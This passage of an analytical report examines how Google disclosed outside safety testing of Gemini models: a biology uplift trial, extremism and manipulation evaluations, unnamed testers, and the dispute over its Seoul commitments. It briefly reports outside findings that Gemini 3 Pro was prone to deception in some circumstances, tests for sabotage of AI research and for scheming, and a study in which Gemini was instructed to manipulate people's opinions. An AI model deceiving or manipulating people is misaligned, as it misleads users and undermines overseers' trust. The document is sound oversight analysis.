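| Core sequence, rate predicted by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core sequence, actual rate | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Growing cells, one of the core tasks, actual rate | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The number of people who succeeded on the main measure differed by only one between the two groups. This is no evidence that AI helped, and it is weak evidence that AI did not help, because so few people in either group succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

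Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells. The difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the range of uncertainty included no effect.

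The trial also helps explain why models that do well on biology tests may not help novices much. On a DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong answers, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise such errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. These results fit the outside testers' later finding that Gemini 3 Pro was of little use to people without training.

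### What the trial can say about Gemini 3 Pro

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes the core tasks as those "necessary to synthesize a virus from scratch". The participants did much less than that, since they did not obtain their own materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into a single project. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial covered only biology, and because it included no trained biologists, it can't show how much AI helps the users who seemed to benefit most from Gemini 3 Pro.

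The trial also does not isolate the effect of Gemini, because participants could switch freely between companies' models, and Gemini 2.5 produced about a third of the text they generated. Google acknowledges that the results concern an earlier Gemini and calls them a "useful signal". But it also includes the trial among the results that show no evidence of Gemini 3 Pro giving attackers uplift in key stages. The trial ended three months before that model's release, so it could not have produced such evidence.

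The trial's age matters more because Google found that Gemini 3 Pro scored notably higher than Deep Think on benchmark questions about assembling DNA, a task on which the trial's models had often misled their users. The trial suggests that higher scores may not help beginners in a laboratory. But its result depended partly on the models' mistakes, so it may not hold for a model that makes fewer of them.

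Repeating the trial for every release would be impractical. METR reports that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and suggests holding trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still reliable. The first trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed costs, so adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place. METR cautions that this schedule suits only models whose developers can strengthen safeguards after release. Google can do this for Gemini models that it runs on its own servers. It also says it is investing in laboratory trials.

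## Outside tests of societal harms

The term "societal" is vague, and its meaning in outside tests of Gemini has narrowed. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, it covered harms that can arise in everyday use, such as stereotyping and factual errors. The outside tests that Google reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro concern harm to democracy, radicalisation and extremism, with an emphasis on users who intend to cause such harm.

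### From bias to extremism

Google's test areas for 1.0 Ultra largely followed government policy texts and included six concerns under societal risks. Google did not define these concerns, so the table gives their usual meanings.

| Concern | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational harm | The model demeans or stereotypes a group | It assumes that a nurse is a woman and a surgeon is a man |
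| Distributional harm | Some groups get fewer of the benefits or more of the costs | It ranks equally qualified job applicants lower if their names sound foreign |
| Neutrality | The model takes sides on a contested question | It tells a user which party to vote for |
| Factuality | The model states something false | It gives a voter the wrong date for an election |
| Robustness | Safe behaviour breaks down under unusual or hostile input | It refuses to write a hateful slogan, then complies when the user misspells a word |
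| Information hazards | True information does harm by reaching the wrong person | It reveals a private person's home address |

Google published no outside findings on any of these. In Google's own tests, the 1.0 models worked less well on images from poorer regions and from places outside North America and Europe, which is the kind of problem an outside group might have looked for.

The quoted passage on Gemini 1.5 mentions societal risks but does not describe them. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google says the outside researchers focused on "democratic harms and radicalisation" but defines neither term. Harm to democracy could include spreading false voting instructions or faking a grassroots campaign. Radicalisation is the process of coming to support extremism. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google names the same two subjects and adds extremism.

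Outside groups may still have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro for bias, but the only published evidence comes from Google. Google released only some high-level findings from outside tests of 2.5 Pro, and its FSF report on Gemini 3 Pro deals with severe harm. Google's own staff checked whether the 2.5 models made "ungrounded inferences", which are guesses about people in a picture that nothing in the picture supports, such as how educated someone is. The models made fewer of these than Gemini 1.5 had, but they made them more often about people with lighter skin.

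The newer focus also leaves out accidental harm. A voter who asks Gemini when the polls close and gets the wrong time may lose the chance to vote. Google's 1.0 list covered that kind of error under factuality, but a test built around malicious users would probably miss it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The researchers who tested 2.5 Pro measured how well it identified harmful inputs and how far it complied with harmful requests. It makes sense to measure these separately because a model can do well on one and badly on the other, and developers would fix the two faults in different ways. For example, a model might recognise a recruitment post for a violent group and still agree to write a similar one, or it might refuse every open request for propaganda but miss one phrased in the group's coded slang.

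Google reports no result for either measure. It describes six areas of outside testing for 2.5 Pro and publishes findings for all except this one and hidden instructions. The evaluations were structured, so the testers probably had compliance rates to report. Google publishes similar rates from its own tests. In its automated red teaming, the violation rate for dangerous content was 24.3% for 2.5 Pro, compared with 43.5% for 1.5 Pro.

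The missing result matters more here than for hidden instructions, because Google published its own figures on those. For harm to democracy and radicalisation, Google says that no internal evaluations "mirror these precise domain harms". The word "precise" leaves room for some overlap, and Google did check its models for hateful content. Its staff reviewed flagged responses by hand and found the violations concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction. But a check for hateful content would miss much extremist recruitment, which may appeal to friendship or a sense of injustice without containing anything hateful.

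Google doesn't say whether the teams that received the outside findings had to act on them.

### The 75,000 prompts to Gemini 3 Pro

Google gives slightly more detail about Gemini 3 Pro. Outside evaluators sent an earlier version of the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects including radicalisation, extremism and harm to democracy. They labelled each response using their own classifier, a model that subject experts had validated. Google DeepMind reports that the overall rate of overtly harmful responses was low.

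The evaluators could hardly have avoided using an automated classifier, since a person spending one minute on each response would need 1,250 hours to read them all. But the reported rate then depends on the classifier's mistakes as well as on Gemini's behaviour, and Google gives no error rates for the classifier. For example, if 1% of responses are harmful, a classifier that catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will report a rate of about 1.8%, and more than half of the responses it flags will be harmless. A classifier that catches only half of the harmful responses and flags no harmless ones will report 0.5%.

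Expert validation is reassuring only if the experts checked difficult cases. For example, in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model to detect manipulative techniques in Gemini's responses. The detecting model was 94.8% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled, but 57.3% accurate on a set chosen to include borderline cases.

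Google also doesn't define "low". A rate of 0.1% would mean 75 harmful responses, and 2% would mean 1,500. A model can also have a low overall rate and still do badly on one subject. If 5,000 of the prompts concerned a single subject, and the model answered a fifth of those harmfully and all other prompts safely, the overall rate would be only 1.3%. Google gives no breakdown by subject. It also gives no score for 2.5 Pro on the same prompts, so readers can't tell whether the newer model was safer.

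The word "overtly" limits the finding further. It covers a leaflet calling for violence, but not a hundred polite letters to newspapers, each written as a different invented citizen, because their harm lies in the deception about who wrote them. Political manipulation often works by looking ordinary, so the test was probably better at detecting help with extremism than harm to democracy.

### Google's study of 610 people

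Google reports the outside test under harmful manipulation. The critical capability level (CCL) for this area describes a model that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations as they interact with it, leading to severe harm. The test probably appears there because Google lists damage to democracy as a possible result of manipulation. For Gemini 1.0, Google treated persuasion as a dangerous capability, separate from the societal risks it listed for outside groups.

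Google's main evidence on manipulation is its own study of 610 people in the UK:

1. Each participant gave a numerical score for their opinion on a topic.
2. Of the participants, 421 discussed the topic with a Gemini model. Google had told the model to win them over to a particular position and had given it manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against.
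3. Participants scored their opinion again, and Google measured whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

Google used odds ratios to compare people who talked to Gemini with people who read flashcards. For example, if 40% of the Gemini group and 25% of the flashcard group signed a petition, their odds of signing would be 40 to 60 and 25 to 75. The odds ratio would be 2, because the first odds are twice the second.

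On most measures, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had significantly more effect than the flashcards. The results did not come close to the alert threshold, and Google found no significant difference between the two models.

The comparison may be weak evidence that the models are equally persuasive. If Google divided the 421 people equally between the models, about 210 talked to each. A study of that size would, more than half the time, miss a rise from 30% to 38% in the share of people who changed their minds.

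In a separate automated test, Google measured how often the models used manipulative techniques. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user reach a decision. Google saw no evidence that using them more often made the model more effective, and it based its judgement about the CCL mainly on the study of people.

Akbulut and colleagues later extended the method to 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and to finance and health as well as public policy. Compared with flashcards, Gemini 3 Pro was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The earlier study of 610 people was a narrow basis for a conclusion about high-stakes situations in general, because it covered only the UK and its petitions and donations match the public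 policy part of the larger study.

### Why neither result can confirm the other

| | Outside test | Google's study |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model produce harmful content? | Does talking to the model change beliefs and behaviour? |
| User's role | Possible wrongdoer | Target of the manipulation |
| Unit of measurement | Responses to about 75,000 prompts | 610 people |
| Version of Gemini 3 Pro | Earlier version | Final version, in the published figures |
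| Result | Low rate of overtly harmful responses, with no figure | More effect than flashcards, but below the alert threshold |

A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. A model that refused every request for extremist propaganda but persuaded most people to adopt its view on tax policy would appear safe in the outside test but dangerous in Google's study. One that wrote propaganda for anyone who asked but persuaded nobody in conversation would get the opposite results. The reassuring result from one test therefore doesn't make the other test's result more credible.

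Akbulut and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a model's rate of harmful responses tells us much about its influence on people, even if training it to refuse harmful requests also makes it less manipulative. In conversations about public policy, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its responses when told to use them, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change, though this was only a correlation. If the amount of manipulation in a conversation is a poor guide to its effect, the rate of harmful responses to a different set of prompts is likely to be a worse one.

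Google calls the outside findings on CBRN, cybersecurity and machine learning research consistent with its own, but describes this one as a "useful complement". That description is accurate because the outside test addressed whether the model would agree to help a user with harmful aims. Google's study couldn't show this, since the model already had instructions to persuade.

To check Google's result, an outside group would have to run a similar study of people. Akbulut and colleagues have published their protocols and materials, which would make this easier.

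Even then, nobody would have measured how Gemini's writing affects people who never talk to it. Someone trying to sway an election could probably publish Gemini's writing more easily than get voters to chat with it. The outside evaluators counted how often the model produced harmful material, but Google reports no test of whether that material would persuade anyone. Akbulut and colleagues say they did not assess Gemini as a tool for producing manipulative content, and that their work only partly addresses manipulation of groups or whole societies.

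## Which governments and companies are named as testers

Google has named four outside testers in blog posts and statements to journalists: UK AISI, which is a government body, and the private organisations Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The passages on external testing in the reports on Gemini 1.0, 2.5 and 3 Pro name no testers, and none of Google's reports link an outside finding to a named group.

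### The four names and where they appear

In August 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that UK AISI, Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's launch announcement for Gemini 3 on 18 November, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), reported that UK AISI had received "early access" and that Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode "and more" had made independent assessments. In December, Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) named the same three private testers, again adding "and more", so the public list is incomplete.

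UK AISI tests advanced models for the British government and researches how to make them safer. Apollo tests models for scheming and deception, and Dreadnode works on the security of AI systems. Google counts Vaultis among its "industry experts" but does not describe its field.

Given these specialities, Apollo probably ran the deception tests, and Dreadnode is a likely candidate for the cybersecurity tests, but Google confirms neither. Nothing it has published indicates who judged the nuclear answers or who sent Gemini 3 Pro 75,000 prompts about extremism and related subjects.

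| Model | Testers named in Google's report | Testers named elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | None | None for this model specifically |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | None in the quoted passage | "A government body", unnamed, in Google's OECD filing |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | None | None for this model specifically |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | UK AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, in TIME |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | The same four, in the launch post |

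UK AISI probably tested some of the earlier models too. According to Isaac and Larter, Google DeepMind has worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its "most capable models", a description that fitted 1.0 Ultra a month later. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini. UK AISI is therefore the most likely candidate for the unnamed government body that tested 1.5.

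None of this shows that the institute had those models before the public did. Four major developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in 2023 to allow testing of their systems before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the institute pre-release access.

### How many groups tested Gemini 3 Pro

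In the FSF report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind attributes the outside results to "third party evaluator(s)" without naming them or making clear whether one group or several ran a given test. The report describes six sets of outside tests, covering chemical and biological risks, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, sabotage of AI research, and misaligned goals. Google says it works with "a set" of groups, so there was presumably more than one, but it doesn't say how many.

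The number of outside testing groups affects how much the findings support one another. Outside testers judged Gemini 3 Pro unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging AI research, and outside testers also found it prone to deception in certain circumstances. A flaw in one group's methods could affect both findings if that group ran both sets of tests, but only one finding if separate groups ran them.

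Readers who knew a tester's name could also look up its methods and past work. Apollo, for instance, has published doubts about what its own scheming tests measure, and readers need to know about those doubts to interpret its results.

A reader who starts from the launch post cannot match the testers' names to their results. The post refers readers to the Gemini 3 model card, which does not mention outside testers and refers readers to the FSF report. That report does not name the testers either. The only outside laboratory it names is Panoplia, for its separate trial. A commentator on thezvi, a Substack newsletter, credited Google with publishing safety results alongside Gemini 3 but could not understand why it had not named the testing institutions.

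### What Google promised in Seoul

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about promises Google had made ten months before the model's release. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul, Google and 15 other companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government announced the agreement that day in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, although TIME and Fortune later placed the summit in February.

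Three of the eight numbered commitments matter here. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, gives their wording:

- **Commitment I** requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it. These assessments should consider "results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", with independent evaluators and companies' home governments among the examples.
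- **Commitment VII** requires public transparency about how companies carry out the first six commitments. It makes an exception where openness would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.
- **Commitment VIII** requires companies to explain "how, if at all, external actors", including governments, take part in assessing the risks of their models.

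The companies also affirmed a list of current best practices, which includes internal and external red teaming for severe threats and public reporting of what models can do. The list does not use the words "as appropriate" and sets no deadline.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March to June 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card. Within days it opened the model to all free Gemini users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions according to TIME.

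Fortune asked Google whether UK AISI or its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, had evaluated the model. In a statement first sent on 2 April, a spokesperson replied that the model had undergone testing before release, "including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report would follow. Google runs both kinds of evaluation itself. When Fortune published its article a week later, Google had still not said whether either institute had evaluated the model.

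On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, defended the delay to TechCrunch by saying that the model was experimental. She said that Google released experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback, that it had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a card when the model was ready for full production.

The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It did not mention external testing, an omission the campaign group PauseAI complains about in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

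Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, gave Fortune two possible explanations for the lack of detailed results. Google might have released its most powerful model before it finished testing, or it might have finished testing and adopted a policy of withholding results until the full release. Google's later disclosures fit parts of both. It published its fullest results in June, when 2.5 Pro became generally available, which fits the second explanation. But UK AISI did not receive the model until after the March release, so at least one outside evaluation had not begun by then.

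On 28 April, Google replaced the card with a longer version that mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google released Preview 05-06 eight days later, which makes it even less clear which version those testers had used.

The June report finally described the outside tests, but it still named no testers and did not say whether any government had taken part. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI announced a protest for 30 June and expected more than 100 people to attend.

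### The lawmakers' letter and Google's answer

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI's British branch released an open letter in which 60 UK parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights. They called the delay a "failure to honour" those commitments and objected to Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies had tested the model.

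Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, lists what they wanted from Google:

1. It should define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible.
2. It should publish safety reports on a set timetable for every future model.
3. It should name the government agencies and independent groups that test each model, and say exactly when they did so.

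In nearly identical statements to TIME and Fortune, Google said it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said its models went through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers in its comments to TIME, and said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after releasing the model on 25 March. The institute therefore could not have influenced the decision to release it, although its findings might have influenced later versions.

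TIME does not report when the three private testers received the model. They may have had it earlier than UK AISI, since Google arranges access with each group separately. But Google has published no evidence that any outside group tested 2.5 Pro before 25 March, and the tests in its technical report used a version dated six weeks later.

Other companies also published late. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first card. When TIME wrote about the letter, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because it was nearby, with Google DeepMind headquartered in London. The campaign was therefore selective, but that doesn't show its complaint about Gemini was wrong.

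### Whether Google kept its commitments

PauseAI distinguishes between the two commitments it quotes. It accuses Google of violating the spirit of Commitment I and of "explicitly" violating Commitment VIII.

Google has a reasonable defence on Commitment I. The firm duty is to assess risks before deployment, and Google says it ran its own evaluations before the March release. It had to consider outside results only "as appropriate", and a company can argue that outside tests are not appropriate for an experimental version it expects to replace within weeks.

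Google's rule of sending its most capable models to outside testers weakens that argument. Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as ahead of its rivals by "meaningful margins", so outside testing was appropriate by Google's own standard. The rule leaves open whether that testing had to happen before 25 March.

Whether outside groups tested 2.5 Pro in time depends on what counts as deployment, which the commitments do not define. If deployment means the production release, they did, because Google did not declare the model generally available until June. If it means giving the public access, Google has shown only that it ran its internal tests beforehand. The second meaning is more natural for a model open to hundreds of millions of people, whatever the release is called. A model can cause harm before its production release, which is presumably why the lawmakers listed a definition of deployment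 first among their demands.

The phrase "if at all" is less useful to Google than "as appropriate". It allows a company to involve no outsiders, but the company must still say so. A company that declines to say whether governments tested its model has not met that requirement. The exception for commercially sensitive information does not help Google either, because it is part of Commitment VII and applies only to the first six commitments. In any case, Google named UK AISI in August.

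PauseAI still overstates its case when it calls the violation explicit. Commitment VIII sets no deadline, does not require a company to name its testers, and does not clearly call for a separate explanation for every model. Google filed the OECD report, which lists a government body among the testers of Gemini 1.5, in April 2025, the same month it left Fortune's question unanswered. A lenient reader could accept that report as a general account of how governments take part, to which the technical report added a description of other outside groups in June.

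On balance, the critics are right that Google fell short of Commitment VIII between April and August 2025. Journalists had asked a simple question about its most capable model, and Google could have answered in one sentence without revealing anything dangerous. Its claim to be meeting its commitments became more credible once it gave part of that answer to TIME. The wording of Commitment I makes the critics' case there weaker, but Google gave UK AISI the model late, which defeated much of the purpose of outside evaluation.

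### Early access to Gemini 3

Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro. It published a model card and a Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) report in the month of release, and named some testers on launch day. This meets part of the lawmakers' third demand, although Google gave no dates for the tests.

"Early access" presumably means that UK AISI had the model before the public did, unlike with 2.5 Pro. That mattered more this time because Google put the model into its search engine on the first day, which it had not done with earlier versions. Pichai also wrote in the launch post that the Gemini app had more than 650 million users a month. A government tester who started a week after launch would be examining a model that much of the public may already be using.

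UK AISI's access to the model does not show that it completed an evaluation. Google does not say how long the institute had the model, what it tested or what it found. The launch post mentions this access separately from the independent assessments by Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, so the FSF report may summarise only the private groups' work.

Google was more cautious with Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's extended reasoning mode, than with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which it released before the outside groups had finished testing. It gave safety testers access to the Gemini 3 mode first and said it would take extra time for their input before offering the mode to subscribers. The Gemini 3 Pro card, which also covers Deep Think, says that safety evaluations in this mode gave results consistent with the original assessment, but it does not say what the outside testers contributed.

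Isaac and Larter announced a wider research partnership with UK AISI in December 2025. Google DeepMind agreed to share models, data and ideas with the institute, and the two planned joint publications. The research topics include monitoring a model's written reasoning, the emotional effects of AI on users, and AI's impact on the economy. Joint publications could make more of the institute's work on Gemini public, but the announcement does not commit either side to publishing the institute's test results for each release.

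### The American government

Fortune had asked about two government institutes in April 2025, but Google's August statements addressed only one. TIME and Fortune report no answer about the other, the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. None of the Google documents discussed here lists it as a Gemini tester under either name. The Gemini 3 launch post refers to "bodies like the UK AISI", which could include CAISI but doesn't establish that it took part.

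This gap matters because the Seoul commitments single out a company's home government, meaning the government of the country where it is headquartered. Companies should consider that government's evaluations as appropriate, and should share with it details too sensitive to publish. For Google, that is the US government. One could argue for Britain instead, since the UK government listed the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind" and DeepMind is based in London. But if the signatory is the parent company, as in the AGORA text, then the US government, which Google has not mentioned, has the stronger claim to this information.

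The clearest evidence of American testing comes from the US government and dates from after Gemini 3 Pro. On 5 May 2026, CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI evaluate models before and after their public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. The announcement names no Gemini model.

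Accounts differ on whether Google had an agreement before May 2026. NIST says the new agreements build on "previously announced partnerships" that have since been renegotiated. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) describes a renegotiated deal with the three companies, which implies that Google had an earlier one. CIO Dive says the earlier partnerships were with OpenAI and Anthropic. If CIO Dive is right, the May 2026 agreement is not evidence that CAISI or its predecessor had tested Gemini before.

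The new agreements may not add much to the public record. They allow testing in classified environments. NIST says they are meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements and inform the government, but it does not promise to publish findings on individual models.

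## What the documents leave out

Google has disclosed more about outside testing over time, from a single paragraph on Gemini 1.0 to findings in every risk area for Gemini 3 Pro, but most of what it discloses is conclusions. To judge them, a reader also needs to know how many groups did the testing, how long they spent, what they tried and what Google did in response. The table shows which of these details Google gave in its main report on each model. The Gemini 1.0 column refers to the revised report. A blank cell means the passage quoted from the Gemini 1.5 report does not cover the item.

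| Item | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | No, only that the set was small | | No | No |
| Dates of testing | Partly: several weeks, December 2023 checkpoint | Partly: several weeks, February 2024 checkpoint | Partly: "a number of weeks", version of 6 May 2025 | No |
| Hours or days spent | No | Partly: one to three days a week for part-time groups | No, only that some groups worked part-time | No |
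| Test design | No, only subject areas | | Partly | Partly |
| Scores | No | | No | One rating, "moderate", for radiological and nuclear risks |
| Testers' own report | No | | No | No |
| Points of disagreement | No | | No | No |
| Changes made because of a finding | No | | No, only which teams received the findings | No |

Google was more specific about how long outside testers spent on Gemini 1.5 Pro than it was for either later model, and it gives no duration for Gemini 3 Pro.

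Google gives much more detail about its own tests than about outside ones. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind says it ran the model 24 times on each machine learning research task, for up to two hours each time. For most tasks, it calculated the margin of error by repeatedly drawing 16 of those runs and keeping the best score. On the same page, it summarises the outside tests of research sabotage without giving the number of tasks, runs or testers.

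### Checking one finding on Gemini 3 Pro

Outside testers who examined chemical and biological risks found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained users but sometimes left less trained users worse off. Google DeepMind says this finding is consistent with its internal evaluations.

Google's own exercise was similar. Its experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage. For each stage, they had a short summary of what someone could find on the internet alone and tried to get something more useful from the model. They found minimal uplift, mostly time savings.

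The internal and outside results agree about time savings, but Google reports no case from its own tests of the model leaving a user worse off. Perhaps its experts saw such cases and Google did not mention them, or perhaps the outside testers found something the internal tests missed. A list of the points where the two sides differed would settle this.

Without scores, readers can't tell how much agreement there was on the rest. "Time-saving" could describe a model that cuts a month of reading to a day or saves ten minutes. "Technically trained" could cover both a chemistry teacher and a professional virologist, so the testers' definition matters too.

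The strength of the finding that answers lacked detail depends on how long the testers spent trying to get detailed ones. Suppose each full day of work gives a tester a 5% chance of finding a way to get usable instructions from the model. Over three weeks, someone working full-time would have a 54% chance of finding one, and someone working one day a week would have a 14% chance. If both found nothing, their reports might read the same, but the full-time tester's would be better evidence that the model doesn't give usable instructions.

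Google also does not date the earlier version it used for its own full CBRN evaluations or the version it gave the outside testers, so it is unclear whether both tested the same model.

Finally, Google attributes the model's limited usefulness to a lack of detail and novelty, but it doesn't make clear whether this explanation is the testers' or its own. The testers' report would show whose it is.

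### Tests not done, tests not reported and unclear cases

When Google does not mention an outside test result, there may have been no test, or Google may not have published the result. Readers often can't tell which from the documents.

Google has sometimes stated plainly that a test did not take place. It wrote that outside groups had not tested the final candidate of Gemini 2.5 Pro or, as of June 2025, any Flash model. Such statements are useful because customers who rely on a Flash model then know to look for other evidence. The Chinese developer Z.ai was equally direct in its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), saying it had commissioned no external testing before release.

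In other cases, Google has confirmed a test but withheld the result. It did this in May 2025 with the outside CBRN tests, and in June with the tests of hidden instructions and radicalisation. More recently, in its answers to the same survey, Google confirmed that it had commissioned outside tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro for CBRN risks, loss of control, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the testers but gave no findings.

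It is unclear whether anyone outside Google tested Gemini 3 Pro for prompt injection, or whether UK AISI completed an evaluation of the model. It is also unclear why the row on disagreements in the table above is empty. Google may have had none to report, or may have resolved them privately.

When the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in April 2025, Kevin Bankston could not tell whether Google's testing was unfinished or only unpublished. By June, Google had acknowledged outside tests and summarised them. The lack of any mention of outside testing in the April card was therefore poor evidence that none would take place, though it would have been equally wrong to assume that testing was complete.

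Even careful assessors can present an uncertain finding as a firm one. The Future of Life Institute looked for independent reviews of companies' own safety evaluations and recorded "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies it studied. Yet its findings quote a reviewer as saying that Google DeepMind has "no formal audit". The reviewer is probably right, because a company would have good reason to publicise an audit, but the evidence shows only that nobody has mentioned one.

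### How outside assessors have judged Google

The most detailed assessments come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In its November 2025 comparison of external testing, the institute noted that Google had not named the organisations that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison's entry for OpenAI's GPT-5 lists nine testers and what each one examined. xAI also withheld names, confirming that Grok 4 had been tested externally but not identifying the testers.

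In its survey answers, Google said that testers could send more queries than ordinary customers, up to limits that depended on the group and the type of test. These limits matter most for large automated tests, where they can determine how many prompts a group can try.

The index published in July 2026 covers Gemini 3.1 Pro and allows a closer comparison. In the table, a "helpful-only" model is one that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

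| | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations named as testers of this model | 3 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Deepest access given | Safety filters off | Helpful-only model | Pre-release version, with its full written reasoning | Helpful-only model |
| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not given | Not given |
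| Publication | Google's own summary | Several arrangements, including publication by testers | Testers may publish after company review; Anthropic also summarises | Not given |

Google's testers had less access than OpenAI's or Meta's, which affects how to read their results. Even with the filters off, a model may refuse because of its training. If a tester reports that the answers lacked detail, the model may not have had the information, or it may have left it out because of that training. A helpful-only model makes it easier to tell which. The longest access period also shrank, from between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro to between two and three for 3.1 Pro.

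Google told the institute that it had the "final say" over what appears in its model cards and technical reports. It selected only one of the publication arrangements listed in the survey, the one in which the company writes its own summary. It also said that it checks each tester's independence, including governance and commercial ties, and that payment never depends on the conclusions. The institute still treats payment by Google and OpenAI as a limit on testers' independence.

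Google also acknowledged in the survey that the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention "very minor" changes it made to the model after the final round of safety evaluations. It had selected the answer for companies that describe all such changes in their documentation, apparently because it does so in its full FSF reports. The institute's grading sheet repeats that answer without Google's qualification, so reviewers who read only the sheet would have thought the card more complete than it was.

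The institute's expert panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic and well above most of the other companies. The panel judged Google's model cards slightly less detailed than theirs. The grade covers six indicators, including internal tests and rewards for finding faults, so it only partly reflects outside testing. On the panel's scale, a C means partial assessments with "little external input".

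MIT's AI Agent Index is less informative on this subject. Its entry *Gemini* covers the Gemini app. Under third-party testing, it lists only unnamed "external raters" who help with red teaming. Raters usually score a model's answers by following a company's instructions, which is not external safety testing. The entry describes Google's internal results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in detail but omits the outside tests of the same model. This may be because the entry refers readers to the model card for full results, whereas Google summarized the outside findings in the technical report.

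Bankston was the harshest commentator. According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, he called the April card "meager" and saw it as part of a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. He also objected to Google's plan to publish its fuller safety report only "once per model family", because versions adapted for purposes such as coding can behave very differently from the original. The later omission from the 3.1 Pro card somewhat supports this objection, although Google considered those changes very minor.

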